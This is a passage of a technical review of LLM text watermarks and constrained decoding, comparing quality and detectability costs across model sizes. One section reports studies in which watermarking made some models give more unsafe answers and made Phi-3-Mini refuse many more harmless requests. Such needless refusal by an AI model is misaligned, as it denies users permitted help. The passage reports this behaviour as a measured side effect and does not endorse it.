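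The Gumbel watermark barely changed the scores at any model size. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.80 on HumanEval both without the watermark and with it at every window length Fernandez and colleagues tried. The identical scores suggest that the watermark changed very little of the text in this test. Piet and colleagues' programming result shows what can happen when the watermark changes more of the text.

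A bigger problem is that a delta of 1 is too weak to be useful. In a separate experiment, Fernandez and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter chat model based on LLaMA answer 1,000 prompts, and set the detector to flag no more than one unmarked text in 100,000. At a delta of 1, the detector caught 0% of the marked answers with a window of 0 and 2% with windows of 1 and 4. At a delta of 4, it caught 70% to 88%. That threshold was strict, but Piet and colleagues accepted false alarms on 2% of texts and also found that only a delta of 2 or more worked efficiently. Their best setting was a delta of 5 at the temperatures most people use.

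A trend across model sizes at a delta of 1 may not hold at a delta of 5. Under greedy decoding with a delta of 5, a green runner-up needs only 0.7% of a red favourite's probability to replace it, so the favourite is certain to be chosen only if its probability exceeds 99.3%. A larger model might exceed the 73% threshold for a delta of 1 much more often than a small one, but not exceed 99.3% much more often.

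### Is it size or certainty?

If certainty protects a model from losing quality under a watermark, parameter count is only a rough proxy for that certainty. Piet and colleagues compared two models with about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The green-list watermark caused 5% to 10% more mistakes in Llama 2 and 2% to 7% more in Mistral, which they attribute to Mistral being more certain of its answers. Yet Mistral had higher entropy than Llama 2 overall, and they conclude that entropy doesn't necessarily follow model size. A model can evidently be certain on one kind of task and uncertain on another, so a size trend found on exam questions may not apply to essays. Greater certainty also makes the watermark harder to detect.

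There is a theoretical argument that larger models are easier to watermark, but it concerns a mark placed in the weights. Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, add a little random noise to one layer of a model and later test whether a text shows traces of that noise. In an idealised case, they derive the bound

β ≤ exp(−d / 16κ)

where β is the chance of missing a marked text, d is the number of altered weights, and κ measures how unevenly different texts respond to changes in those weights. They take this to mean that a bigger model can hide the signal with less harm. But κ was below 50 in the models they measured, so a miss rate of one in a thousand requires only about 5,500 altered weights. A single layer of a small model already has millions. The bound therefore gives little reason to expect a 70-billion-parameter model to do noticeably better than a 7-billion one.

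### Changes in safety and refusals

Accuracy tests can miss changes in how a model handles dangerous requests. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) looked for such changes in Phi-3-Mini, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 8B, mostly at a temperature of 1. They used 3,819 harmful prompts, 680 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the TruthfulQA questions about common falsehoods. Another language model judged the answers.

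All four models became less truthful, and the green-list watermark reduced truthfulness more than the Gumbel one. Safety changed in different directions. Llama and Mistral gave more unsafe answers, while their refusals of harmless requests hardly changed. Qwen2 refused fewer harmless requests (down 7.0% with the green-list watermark and 9.1% with the Gumbel watermark) but gave more unsafe answers (up 1.2% and 3.9%). Verma and colleagues call this loss of safety "guard attenuation".

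Phi-3-Mini showed the opposite change, guard amplification. It gave fewer unsafe answers, but its refusals of harmless requests rose by 14.2% with the green-list mark and 43.5% with the Gumbel mark. It became more cautious but no better at recognising harm. Verma and colleagues point out that a watermark can put the words a model needs for a refusal on the red list and the words for a harmful answer on the green list, or the reverse. They couldn't predict which way a given model would shift.

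To study size, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Larger models gave fewer additional unsafe answers with the green-list watermark but more with the Gumbel watermark, especially on malware and economic harm. Truthfulness fell at every size with both watermarks. This is the best evidence that the direction of a size trend can depend on the watermark, since the models come from one family and the prompts were the same.

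It is unclear how far the trends extend. Verma and colleagues present them only as charts, and in their discussion they call the 7-billion-parameter model the largest, although the series goes up to 14 billion. They also say the green-list watermark makes larger Qwen2.5 models refuse fewer harmless requests, but in a separate experiment it made the 14-billion-parameter model overly cautious. Either the trend stops at 7 billion parameters or the two experiments disagree.

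It is also unclear which Gumbel watermark Verma and colleagues used. The standard version can't produce several different answers to one prompt, so they built a modified one for experiments that need several. The modified version uses the secret scores as weights in a second random draw instead of picking the token with the highest score. This flattens the probabilities, so the watermark is no longer distortion-free. With two possible tokens, for example, one that should appear 90% of the time appears about 82% of the time. They call the Gumbel watermark distortion-free when they discuss model size, but mention only the modified version when they describe their software.

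Neither version would show that distortion-free watermarks inherently do more harm to larger models. If they used the modified version, the watermark distorted the output. The flattening also doesn't obviously explain the trend, because it adds fewer errors when the model is more certain. By the same formula, a token that should appear 99% of the time appears about 96% of the time, a drop of 3 points instead of 8.

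If the tests used the standard version, the added harm would have to average out to zero over all keys, so the trend might be due to the choice of key. Chat software places the same marker before every answer, and a hash with a short window may use only that marker as input for the first token. Every answer in a test would then start from the same secret numbers, and the first few words often determine whether a model refuses. Repeating the size comparison with many keys would show whether the choice of key explains the trend.

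Results for other large models were mixed. Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) and Gemma (27 billion) both gave more unsafe answers with either watermark. Mistral Small also became much less truthful, while Gemma and the 14-billion Qwen2.5 were about as truthful as without a watermark. Verma and colleagues conclude that scale gives no protection. This is sound practical advice, since none of the larger models was reliably unaffected, but it doesn't rule out a trend within a model family. Their Qwen2.5 results for the green-list watermark suggest one.

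Verma and colleagues also propose a fix: generate two to four watermarked answers and have a separate reward model, trained on human preferences, pick the best. With four answers, every model they tested was at least about as truthful as its unmarked version, and unsafe answers and needless refusals mostly fell. Choosing the best of two hardly affected detection. On Llama 8B, the detector missed 6.4% of green-list texts instead of 6.5%, and 3.3% of Gumbel texts instead of 2.5%. Choosing the most fluent answer instead didn't work.

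The repair makes up for the lost quality with extra computation. Verma and colleagues' comparison favors the watermark because it sets the best of several watermarked answers against a single unwatermarked one. Picking the best of several would have improved the unwatermarked model's results too.

### Models with 70 billion parameters and reasoning models

The largest models with published results were tested in a medical study, *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (Rieff, Staab and colleagues, 2026). It gave 2,000 questions from US medical licensing exams to models with 8 to 70 billion parameters under five watermarks, each at several strengths. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy stayed within the margin of error of its unmarked accuracy under all five, while Llama 3.1 8B lost accuracy more broadly. This comparison within one model family agrees with the 2023 trend and, unlike the 2023 test, includes watermarks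 strong enough to detect.

Two medical models with 70 billion parameters did much worse. The green-list watermark lowered OpenBioLLM 70B's accuracy by 17.4 points, from 73.6%, at settings where the detector caught at least 99% of marked texts. UltraMedical 70B also lost accuracy at high detection rates. Rieff and colleagues conclude that size alone can't explain which models keep their accuracy. Specialised training may have lowered these models' confidence in their answers or made them more sensitive to odd wording, but the accuracy scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

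Multiple-choice accuracy also measures only part of the damage. Rieff and colleagues had a language model check the written reasoning for errors, and compared a sample of its judgements with a physician's. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, one watermark lowered accuracy by 3.2 points but raised the rate of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 11.4% to 26.3%. The faults included invented drugs and misspelled diseases. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, whose accuracy held steady, this rate nearly doubled at stronger watermark settings. A large model may be better at choosing the right answer despite errors in its reasoning, but that is little help to a doctor who reads the reasoning.

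For reasoning models, the effect of a watermark depends heavily on which part of the output is marked. Rieff and colleagues applied the green-list watermark to four such models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. When they marked both the reasoning and the final answer at a delta of 5, total output grew by 36% to 69%, as the models kept rechecking facts they had already established. The final answers stayed about as accurate, so an accuracy test would miss the extra text that the operator pays for. The reasoning got worse at every size, but the judge found a significant rise in potentially harmful reasoning only in the smaller models.

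Marking only the final answer avoided nearly all of this. The reasoning was as good as that of the unmarked models, and the output didn't get longer. *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026) reports a similarly small loss for a watermark designed for reasoning models. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, a DeepSeek model scored 71.34 with the mark and 71.52 without it, while other watermarks often lowered scores noticeably. For these models, which tokens are marked seems to matter more than the number of parameters.

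### SynthID-Text, Google's production watermark

Google uses a watermark called SynthID-Text in its Gemini models. It draws a set of candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them, with secret scores deciding each match. If each match has two candidates, the watermark is distortion-free. Larger matches make it stronger but distort the output.

In Ye and colleagues' test, a watermark of this type did far less harm than the green-list one. At 90% detection, the loss of factual accuracy was slightly smaller in the larger models: 2.9 points in the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, 2.7 in the 8-billion Llama and 2.4 in the 14-billion Qwen2.5. At 98% detection, the losses were 4.2, 4.8 and 4.5 points, with no decline as size increased.

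Rieff and colleagues found that SynthID-Text lowered quality only at detection rates above about 90%. At 99%, it was one of the more harmful watermarks they tested, and OpenBioLLM 70B lost 11.4 points of accuracy. An operator who can tolerate missing one marked text in ten therefore loses much less quality than one who wants to catch nearly all of them.

Google's researchers, who introduced SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024, ran a large live test in which Gemini users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers, and they found no meaningful difference in the ratings. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't bother people in everyday use. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because someone who gives an answer a thumbs-up may not have noticed a wrong date or a misnamed drug. The test also didn't compare model sizes.

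## Watermarks: the cost of staying detectable

When a model assigns nearly all its probability to one token, a watermark rarely changes which token is chosen. This preserves text quality but makes the watermark harder to detect. If larger models are more often this confident, they may seem to lose less quality at a fixed delta only because their watermarks are weaker. When every model must meet the same detection rate, the larger model's advantage can shrink or disappear.

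### How certainty weakens the signal

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* turns the number of green tokens in a text into a score:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The score z is how many standard deviations G lies above the number expected by chance. The paper's detector flags a text when z exceeds 4, which in theory happens to about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text needs at least 129 green tokens to be flagged.

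The number of green tokens a watermark produces depends on entropy. The paper uses a variant called spike entropy, S = Σ p_k / (1 + m·p_k), where the p_k are the next-token probabilities and m is a constant set by delta and γ. Like ordinary entropy, it rises as the probabilities spread out. The paper proves that the expected number of green tokens is at least the product of T, the average spike entropy, and a second constant set by delta and γ.

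The researchers checked this with OPT-1.3B on 200-token continuations of news-like text, using a delta of 2. The average spike entropy was 0.81, which guarantees an average of about 142 green tokens. The actual average was about 160, and the detector caught 98.4% of the texts. All the misses came from the quarter of texts with the lowest entropy. One of them, with a z of −1.13, reproduced a sports article word for word, so the detector had no way to distinguish it from the human-written original.

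### A two-token example

Suppose only two tokens are possible at every step, one of them is green, and delta is 2. The watermark then multiplies the green token's odds by 7.4. The more likely token is green under half the keys and red under the other half, so the table shows the average of the two cases.

| Probability of the likelier token | 60% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a green token if the likelier one is green | 91.7% | 98.5% | 99.9% |
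| Chance of a green token if the other one is green | 83.1% | 45.1% | 6.9% |
| Average | 87.4% | 71.8% | 53.4% |
| Excess over the 50% expected by chance | 37.4 points | 21.8 points | 3.4 points |
| Tokens needed for z = 4 | 29 | 85 | about 3,450 |
| Tokens changed in a text of that length | 11 | 18 | 117 |

With γ at one half and an excess e (written as a fraction), the formula for z gives an expected score of 2e√T, so reaching 4 takes (2/e)² tokens. Cutting the excess by a factor of eleven therefore multiplies the required length by about 120.

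The last row measures distortion, or how much probability the watermark moves from one token to the other. When the likelier token has a probability of 60%, the watermark moves 31.7 points if that token is green and 43.1 if the other one is, an average of 37.4. This average always equals the excess of green tokens in this example, because all the moved probability goes to the green token, whose probability without a watermark averages 50% over the two cases. The more certain model has less distortion per token, but detecting its watermark takes so much more text that the total per detected passage rises from 11 changed tokens to 117.

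Operators usually can't ask for a longer answer, so they would have to raise delta. To reach z = 4 in 200 tokens, the excess has to be 14.1 points, or about 28 changed tokens, however certain the model is. But the changes get worse as certainty rises. When the more likely word has a probability of 60%, a delta of 0.6 is enough, and almost half the changes are toward that word. At 99%, delta has to be 3.7, and 27 of the 28 changes replace the more likely word with one that had a probability of 1%.

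The example is simplified. An expected score of 4 means that about half of the passages score lower. In a real vocabulary, two plausible words share a colour half the time, and then the watermark can't favour either. That halves the excess and quadruples the required lengths, to about 114 and 13,800 tokens. The example also leaves out how one changed token affects everything after it, and it counts a swap of "large" for "big" the same as a wrong date. Above all, it gives every token the same certainty, whereas real text mixes free choices with forced ones. That mix may be why Llama 3.1 70B kept its accuracy under detectable watermarks in Rieff and colleagues' medical test, since a written explanation allows many wordings even when only one answer is right.

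Distortion-free watermarks have this problem too, because under any single key they still favour some tokens over others. *SimpleMark* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a watermark that changed nothing under every individual key could not carry even one bit of information. When one token has a probability of 100%, no secret number can change the choice, so the watermark cannot add a signal. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) found that the share of green tokens rises with entropy across various watermark designs. On a very certain model, a distortion-free watermark mostly loses detectability, while a green-list watermark with a raised delta also loses quality.

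### Rewriting text with models of different sizes

*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of how model size affects this trade-off. Pierre Fernandez also led the 2023 benchmark test, in which the largest of three models lost the least. The 2025 study had models rewrite existing text while a watermark was active, as a publisher might do to trace copies of a book. It covered 17 models from the SmolLM, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters.

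For prose, the models rewrote 100 passages of about 200 tokens from novels by Charles Dickens, using different watermarks and settings. Mistral 7B then scored how natural each version was as a rewriting of the original. In every model family, larger models produced better rewritings at comparable watermark strength. But it was hard to make the larger models' text strongly detectable at any setting. When a strong watermark was required, only small models offered the best available combination of quality and detectability.

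Two features of the test complicate this result. The researchers dropped any setting at which more than 30% of the rewritings were much longer or shorter than the original. Small models with strong watermarks failed that check more often, so the comparison includes only the small models that coped. The prompt also told each model to strictly preserve the original's meaning, style and structure. A model that follows this instruction well will stay close to the original text, which leaves it few choices of wording. Part of the trend may therefore come from how well models follow instructions, and might not appear when they write new text.

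In the code experiment, Llama models rewrote 1,138 short Python programs with the Gumbel watermark, and the researchers then ran each program's tests. They set the detector to flag one unwatermarked program in 1,000. The detection figures below count only programs that still worked, because broken ones often contained repetitive text that inflated the detection score.

| | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion |
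|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that still worked, temperature 1.0 | 59% | 81% | 92% | 92% |
| Temperature 1.2 | 44% | 73% | 89% | 92% |
| Temperature 1.4 | 16% | 53% | 71% | 90% |
| Working programs detected, temperature 1.0 | 1% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Temperature 1.2 | 7% | 5% | 11% | 0% |
| Temperature 1.4 | 29% | 13% | 29% | 0% |

On this task, the 70-billion-parameter model was harder to watermark than the 8-billion-parameter model at equal quality. Raising the temperature barely strengthened the larger model's watermark, though it should have helped. Even at 1.4, the median working program had a p-value of 0.36, where unmarked text would average about 0.5. The share of working programs was about the same for the smaller model at a temperature of 1.2 (89%) and the larger one at 1.4 (90%), but the detector caught 11% of the smaller model's programs and none of the larger model's.

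Fernandez and colleagues conclude that smaller models can offer a better trade-off on code, but the table doesn't show a steady trend with size. The 8-billion-parameter model was at least as detectable as the two smaller ones at every temperature and produced far more working programs, so the trade-off worsens only between 8 and 70 billion parameters. The models at those two sizes also come from different releases, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, and may have been trained differently after pretraining, so comparing them can't separate the effect of size from the effect of that training.

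### Does entropy fall with size or with post-training?

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), who introduced SynthID-Text in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, write that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain, and that training on human feedback can also reduce entropy. Most large models that people use have also had heavy post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining to make it a useful assistant.

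Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, separated the two effects in Llama 2 and Llama 3 by comparing pretrained models with their post-trained versions, and models with 8 or 13 billion parameters with models of 70 billion. They measured the branching factor, which is e raised to the average entropy per token (in natural logarithms) and can be read as the number of plausible next tokens. A branching factor of 1 means that only one next token is possible at each step.

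Post-training typically cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer, the drop could be as large as tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. Yang and colleagues found that post-training accounted for around 80% or more of the combined influence of post-training, model size, model generation and prompt complexity on every task. Size mattered more on tasks with long inputs, such as multiple-choice questions with worked examples, but still far less than post-training.

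A separate measurement on science questions, at a temperature of 0.6, gives a sense of how small the effect of size can be:

| | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1.35 | 1.31 |
| Post-trained to follow instructions | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| Trained to reason at length | 1.23 | 1.23 |

The larger model has about a tenth less entropy in the first two rows, but size makes no difference in the last row. The low temperature compresses all these numbers, so they understate how much post-training matters under ordinary sampling.

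The training recipe matters too. In OLMo-2, a family whose developers released the intermediate versions, training on example answers reduced the branching factor by 42.3% in the 7-billion-parameter model but by only 14.9% in the 13-billion-parameter one. In the larger model, the later stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, had the bigger effect.

This fits an odd result in the rewriting study, where Gemma 3 models almost never reached strong detection, even at 1 billion parameters, because their output had very low entropy at every size. Larger models are probably somewhat more certain, but changing the post-training recipe can alter detectability more than making the model ten times larger. Isolating the effect of size would require models from one family with identical post-training, which the comparisons of released chat models don't provide.

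### Code, mathematics and other text with few acceptable wordings

Some tasks leave a model of any size with few choices. After the opening of a standard loop in a program, nearly every character is forced. Dates in a fixed format and memorised quotations are similarly constrained. In mathematics, a model can vary the words that explain a step but not the result of 12 × 7. *CATMark* (2025) describes how a strong watermark breaks code, while a weak one leaves too few green tokens for the detector.

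Programs do contain some free choices, mainly names and comments. In one example from Fernandez and colleagues, the model renamed a variable from "verdict" to "result" and shortened another from "number" to "n". The function still worked, and the p-value of its watermark test fell from 0.12 to 0.003, which is still too high for a threshold of one false alarm in 1,000.

One remedy is to mark only the tokens where the model has more than one plausible choice. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) introduces SWEET, which leaves low-entropy tokens unmarked and excludes them from the detector's count. The two-token example shows why this could help. Suppose 90% of tokens have a preferred word with 99% probability and the rest have one with 60%. With a delta of 2 on every token, reaching z = 4 takes about 860 tokens of text and changes 59 of them. Marking and counting only the uncertain 10% takes about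 290 tokens of text and changes 11.

The gains have been smaller in practice. When Fernandez and colleagues compared methods on code with Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening SWEET or the ordinary green-list watermark broke programs faster than strengthening several other methods did. No method kept most programs working and also made most of them detectable. The programs in the two test sets averaged 80 and 180 tokens, and programs that short may have too few uncertain tokens.

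A detector can also use entropy without any change to the watermark. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, give each token a weight that rises with its entropy, and report better detection in low-entropy text. In the two-token mixture, ideal weights would cut the required length from 860 tokens to about 270. Fernandez and colleagues tried simply ignoring tokens below an entropy threshold in Dickens text rewritten by Llama 3B. Even where a threshold helped, detection improved by no more than 20%. Their detector had only the rewritten text, not the original, so its entropy estimates were probably wrong for some tokens. A detector for chatbot answers has a similar problem without the user's prompt.

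Longer texts make a watermark easier to detect because z grows with the square root of length. This works very well for prose. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama rewrote Dickens in chunks, the typical p-value fell from about 10⁻¹⁹ for 500-token documents to 10⁻¹⁴⁹ for 1,500-token ones. But Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually falls as an answer goes on, so later tokens tend to carry less signal.

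Repeated text can also cause false alarms if a detector counts the same phrase many times. Fernandez and colleagues (2023) ran detectors on 100,000 Wikipedia texts with ten keys and found many more false alarms than the formula for z predicts. One unwatermarked article about an insect, full of repeated formatting tokens, had an apparent p-value of 10⁻²¹. An exact statistical test that counts each combination of context and token only once largely solved the problem. But code and templates are often repetitive, so under this rule a long program may have few more tokens to count than a short one.

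Better watermark designs can also reduce the length of text needed for detection. *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2023) analyses text made of independent tokens with an average entropy of h. Earlier methods needed a length proportional to 1/h², while the best possible method needs a length roughly proportional to (1/h) × log(1/h). If text becomes more predictable and its entropy falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the required length grows a hundredfold with the earlier methods and twentyfold with the best possible one.

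In *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) consider a harder goal, a watermark that nobody without the key can notice and that survives edits. Earlier schemes generally needed many tokens whose entropy grew with the size of the vocabulary. Theirs needs only one bit of entropy, as in a coin toss, in each of a fixed share of the tokens, provided the text is long enough. It then tolerates random replacement of almost half the tokens, assuming that a certain cryptographic problem is hard. A branching factor of 1.28, as in the post-trained 70-billion-parameter Llama, corresponds to an average of 0.36 bits per token. Such a model could meet the condition if its entropy is concentrated in a minority of tokens, though a ten-line function would still be too short for the guarantee to help.

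Among watermarks already in use, Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text was easier to detect than the Gumbel watermark, especially at low entropy. They tested it on answers to everyday questions from models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In the rewriting study, the Gumbel watermark did better on both prose and code under ordinary sampling, so the best choice seems to depend on the task.

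Applying a watermark takes a smaller share of the total computation as models grow. On Gemma 7B, SynthID-Text slowed generation by 0.57% and the green-list watermark by 0.28%, and Dathathri and colleagues note that the computation for watermarking stays constant as the model grows. Detection, however, can take more computation for larger models. A standard detector needs only the key and the text, but one that uses entropy normally has to run the language model again. *Invisible Entropy* (2025) avoids this with a separate model of only 130 million parameters that predicts which tokens had high entropy. In its tests on code, this predictor worked better than estimating entropy with a 3-billion-parameter code model.

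## Constrained decoding: what masking tokens does to answers

Constrained decoding prevents a model from generating certain tokens, rather than making them less likely as a green-list watermark does. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes avoiding harmful words and enforcing a data format as two uses of the same operation.

Researchers have measured the effects of format constraints at many model sizes, mostly because companies need answers in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that other software can read. They have tested word bans on only a few models, so most of the evidence about safety is indirect. In that evidence, accuracy losses shrink with size in some model families and barely change in others. Some of the loss, often most of it, comes from asking for a format rather than from masking tokens.

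### What the mask does to the probabilities

After removing the forbidden tokens, the program divides each remaining probability by the sum of them all:

q(s_t) = p(s_t) / Z_t if the token s_t is allowed, and 0 if it is not

Here p(s_t) is the model's probability for the token, given the text so far, and Z_t is the combined probability of all allowed tokens at step t. If the model puts 95% of its probability on allowed tokens, Z_t is 0.95 and each of them becomes about 5% more likely. If it puts only 2% on them, each becomes fifty times as likely, and the program is choosing among tokens to which the model gave very little probability. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) identifies such low values of Z_t as the main source of the errors that masking causes.

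The mask checks only whether the text so far can still end in a permitted way, not how likely the model is to finish that way. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A model writes five digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so each of the 32 strings has a probability of 1/32. The rule permits 00000 and the sixteen strings that start with 1. Both digits are allowed at the first step, so the mask does nothing there. But if the first digit is 0, the mask forces the other four to be 0 as well.

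| String | No constraint | Masking digit by digit | Discarding forbidden strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| Each of the 16 strings starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| Each of the 15 forbidden strings | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the ideal result, in which the permitted strings keep their original proportions. Masking instead gives all the probability of the fifteen forbidden strings to the one permitted string that begins the same way. Similarly, in ordinary text, if a rule bans the name of a drug, the model can still write "The drug is called" and then has to supply another name.

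The exact correction multiplies each allowed token's probability by the chance that the model would then produce a permitted text. Computing that chance is impractical because it requires considering every possible continuation. Özgü and colleagues trained a small predictor to estimate it from information the masking software already has. Compared with plain masking on their test grammars, the predictor reduced a standard measure of distance from the ideal distribution to a quarter or a fifth, and took at most 25% longer. A method that approaches the ideal by repeated sampling took up to twenty times as long as masking.

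### When masking cannot lower accuracy

A theorem from October 2026 limits the harm masking can do. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that if the prompt, the required format and the model's reasoning stay the same, masking cannot lower expected accuracy as long as the correct answer satisfies the constraint. The proof is short:

1. Without a mask, the probability of the correct answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
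2. If the constraint permits the correct answer, the mask removes none of those tokens. It only divides each token's probability by Z_t.
3. The probability of the correct answer is therefore its original value divided by Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T, where T is the number of tokens.
4. No Z_t is greater than 1, so the result is at least as large as the original.

The probability of a correct answer rises whenever the mask removes a wrong continuation that the model had given some probability. A similar argument applies to greedy decoding, since the most probable token remains the most probable after the mask removes some of the others.

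The five-digit example is consistent with the theorem. If the correct string is 10110, masking leaves its probability at 1/32, which is no lower than before but well below the ideal 1/17.

The conditions matter in practice. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it is also in the required format, so "28.00" is already wrong if the rule asks for a whole number. A human reader would accept that answer, so the mask can lower accuracy by that reader's standard. The theorem also treats the reasoning as fixed. A mask applied to the reasoning itself may block good lines of thought as well as bad ones, so it can raise or lower accuracy.

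### Why a safety rule can break the condition

A safety rule restricts content, so it can block the correct answer, whereas a format rule usually permits it because almost any content fits into a JSON field. Suppose a worker at a poison control centre asks which gas forms when someone mixes bleach with ammonia, and the model assigns "chloramine" a probability of 95%. If the operator's blocklist includes that word, Z_t, the probability left on permitted tokens, is 0.05. The correct answer becomes impossible, and every wrong one becomes twenty times as likely. A larger model might assign the right word a probability of 99%, which would protect it from a weak watermark but not from a ban. Softer methods, which only reweight tokens, leave the right word possible.

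In a preliminary test of this kind, Nguyen and colleagues told models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but allowed them to output only ten other words, such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Disappointing".

| | Accuracy without a mask | Accuracy with the labels forbidden | Points lost | Relative rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 81.6% | 76.0% | 5.6 | 30% |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.6% | 83.4% | 9.2 | 124% |
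| Qwen3.5 2B | 89.6% | 80.8% | 8.8 | 85% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 94.6% | 85.8% | 8.8 | 163% |

The larger model of each pair lost at least as many points as the smaller one, and its errors rose more. This is the closest available approximation to testing a safety blocklist on models of different sizes, but the evidence is weak because it covers only two sizes per family, none above 4 billion parameters. The models were also still prompted for the two forbidden words, and might have done better if told about the substitution. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the result more optimistically because most answers kept the right meaning in other words.

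Word bans can also be nearly harmless. In *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), models played the Italian version of Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using several closely related ones. Gemma 3 4B obeyed the rules on 91.2% of cards when it was only asked to avoid the forbidden words, and on 96.4% when a mask made it go back and choose again whenever it completed one. The masked descriptions were, if anything, easier to guess. When Gemma was the guesser, the target word was among its ten most likely guesses for 17.0% of the masked descriptions and 11.3% of the others.

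Taboo may differ from the film reviews because a Taboo card leaves many good descriptions available, while in a classification task a single word is the whole answer. Banning a few terms should therefore do little damage to general advice and much more to answers about names, doses or chemical formulas.

Candussio and colleagues also found two practical problems with word bans. Their simplest mask blocked every token that could begin a forbidden word, which also removed harmless words that start the same way. When they masked gpt-oss-20b, a model from OpenAI, it more often gave away the target word itself, which the mask didn't cover. A blocklist can similarly push a model from one unwanted word to another. The two models have different designs and developers, so the experiment can't show a trend with size.

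### Format constraints at different model sizes

The broadest comparison is by Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*. They gave models problems in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic, and asked for the reasoning and the answer in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. They then repeated the test with a mask that enforced the format. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three subjects and four formats for the two model families with more than one size.

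| | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in free text | 62.5% | 67.1% | 67.7% | 72.7% |
| Change with a format request | −6.6 | −5.8 | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| Change with a request and a mask | −8.7 | −8.0 | −6.7 | −2.3 |
| Extra loss from the mask | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

In Qwen3, the total loss is nearly the same at both sizes, and the part due to the mask doesn't shrink. In OLMo, the total falls by about two thirds. Some of that fall comes from a flawed baseline, because 16% of the larger OLMo model's free-text answers to the logic puzzles were guesses without any reasoning. Requiring a reasoning field prevented these guesses and made the format look helpful. Without the puzzles, the losses are 7.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.5 for the 32-billion one. The two OLMo models also come from different releases, so they may differ in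 training as well as size.

Across the six open models that Lee and colleagues tested, the format request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. The mask also raised the share of outputs in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%.

Nguyen and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out the extra loss from the mask, because in these tests the mask also applied to the reasoning, and Lee and colleagues accepted correct answers in the wrong format. Some of the grammars also excluded useful text. The XML grammar banned the characters < and > inside the reasoning, although solutions about inequalities normally use them. Adding the mask to the XML request lowered the mathematics scores of the four models in the table by another 4 to 8 points. The JSON mask allows both characters but still lowered the mathematics scores of three of the four models, so the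 ban can't fully explain the losses.

Luv Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, attributes the performance loss to the decoder, whereas others attribute most of it to the request. Verma stresses that each measurement holds only for the model, task and software tested.

Masking can work particularly badly when the prompt doesn't mention the format. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested this on school mathematics, counting an answer as usable only if it was correct and valid JSON. Qwen2.5 7B gave usable answers to 74.3% of questions with a simple written request for JSON, but only 32.8% with a mask and no request. Llama 3.1 8B did better with the mask (52.5%) than with the request (44.4%). Prompts that another AI system had refined over several rounds reached 84% to 87% without a mask. These results are relevant to safety because an operator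 can apply a blocklist without telling the model, just as the mask was applied here without a request for JSON.

Recent closed models did much better in Lee and colleagues' tests. With a JSON mask, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose by 1.6 points and Grok 4.1 Fast's by 4.3. GPT-5 nano, an older model, still lost an average of 8.0 points across the four formats. Lee and colleagues leave open whether scale or training explains the improvement. Training seems more likely, since Haiku is the small model in Anthropic's range.

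Results from GPT-5.4 nano support that reading. Its mathematics score rose slightly with the JSON mask but fell from 88.9% to 29.5% with the XML mask, as it filled the answer field with phrases about solving the problem instead of a solution. GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% on the same test. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training on structured output concentrated on JSON. If so, the model learned to tolerate JSON constraints, and that ability may not extend to a blocklist it has never trained with.

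### Losses and gains in models below 4 billion parameters

Small models can perform much worse when a mask leaves no room for reasoning. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested models that run on cheap hardware on simple problems in arithmetic, logic and tracking objects. It compared a written request for JSON with a mask that allowed only a JSON object containing the final answer.

| | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
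|---|---|---|---|
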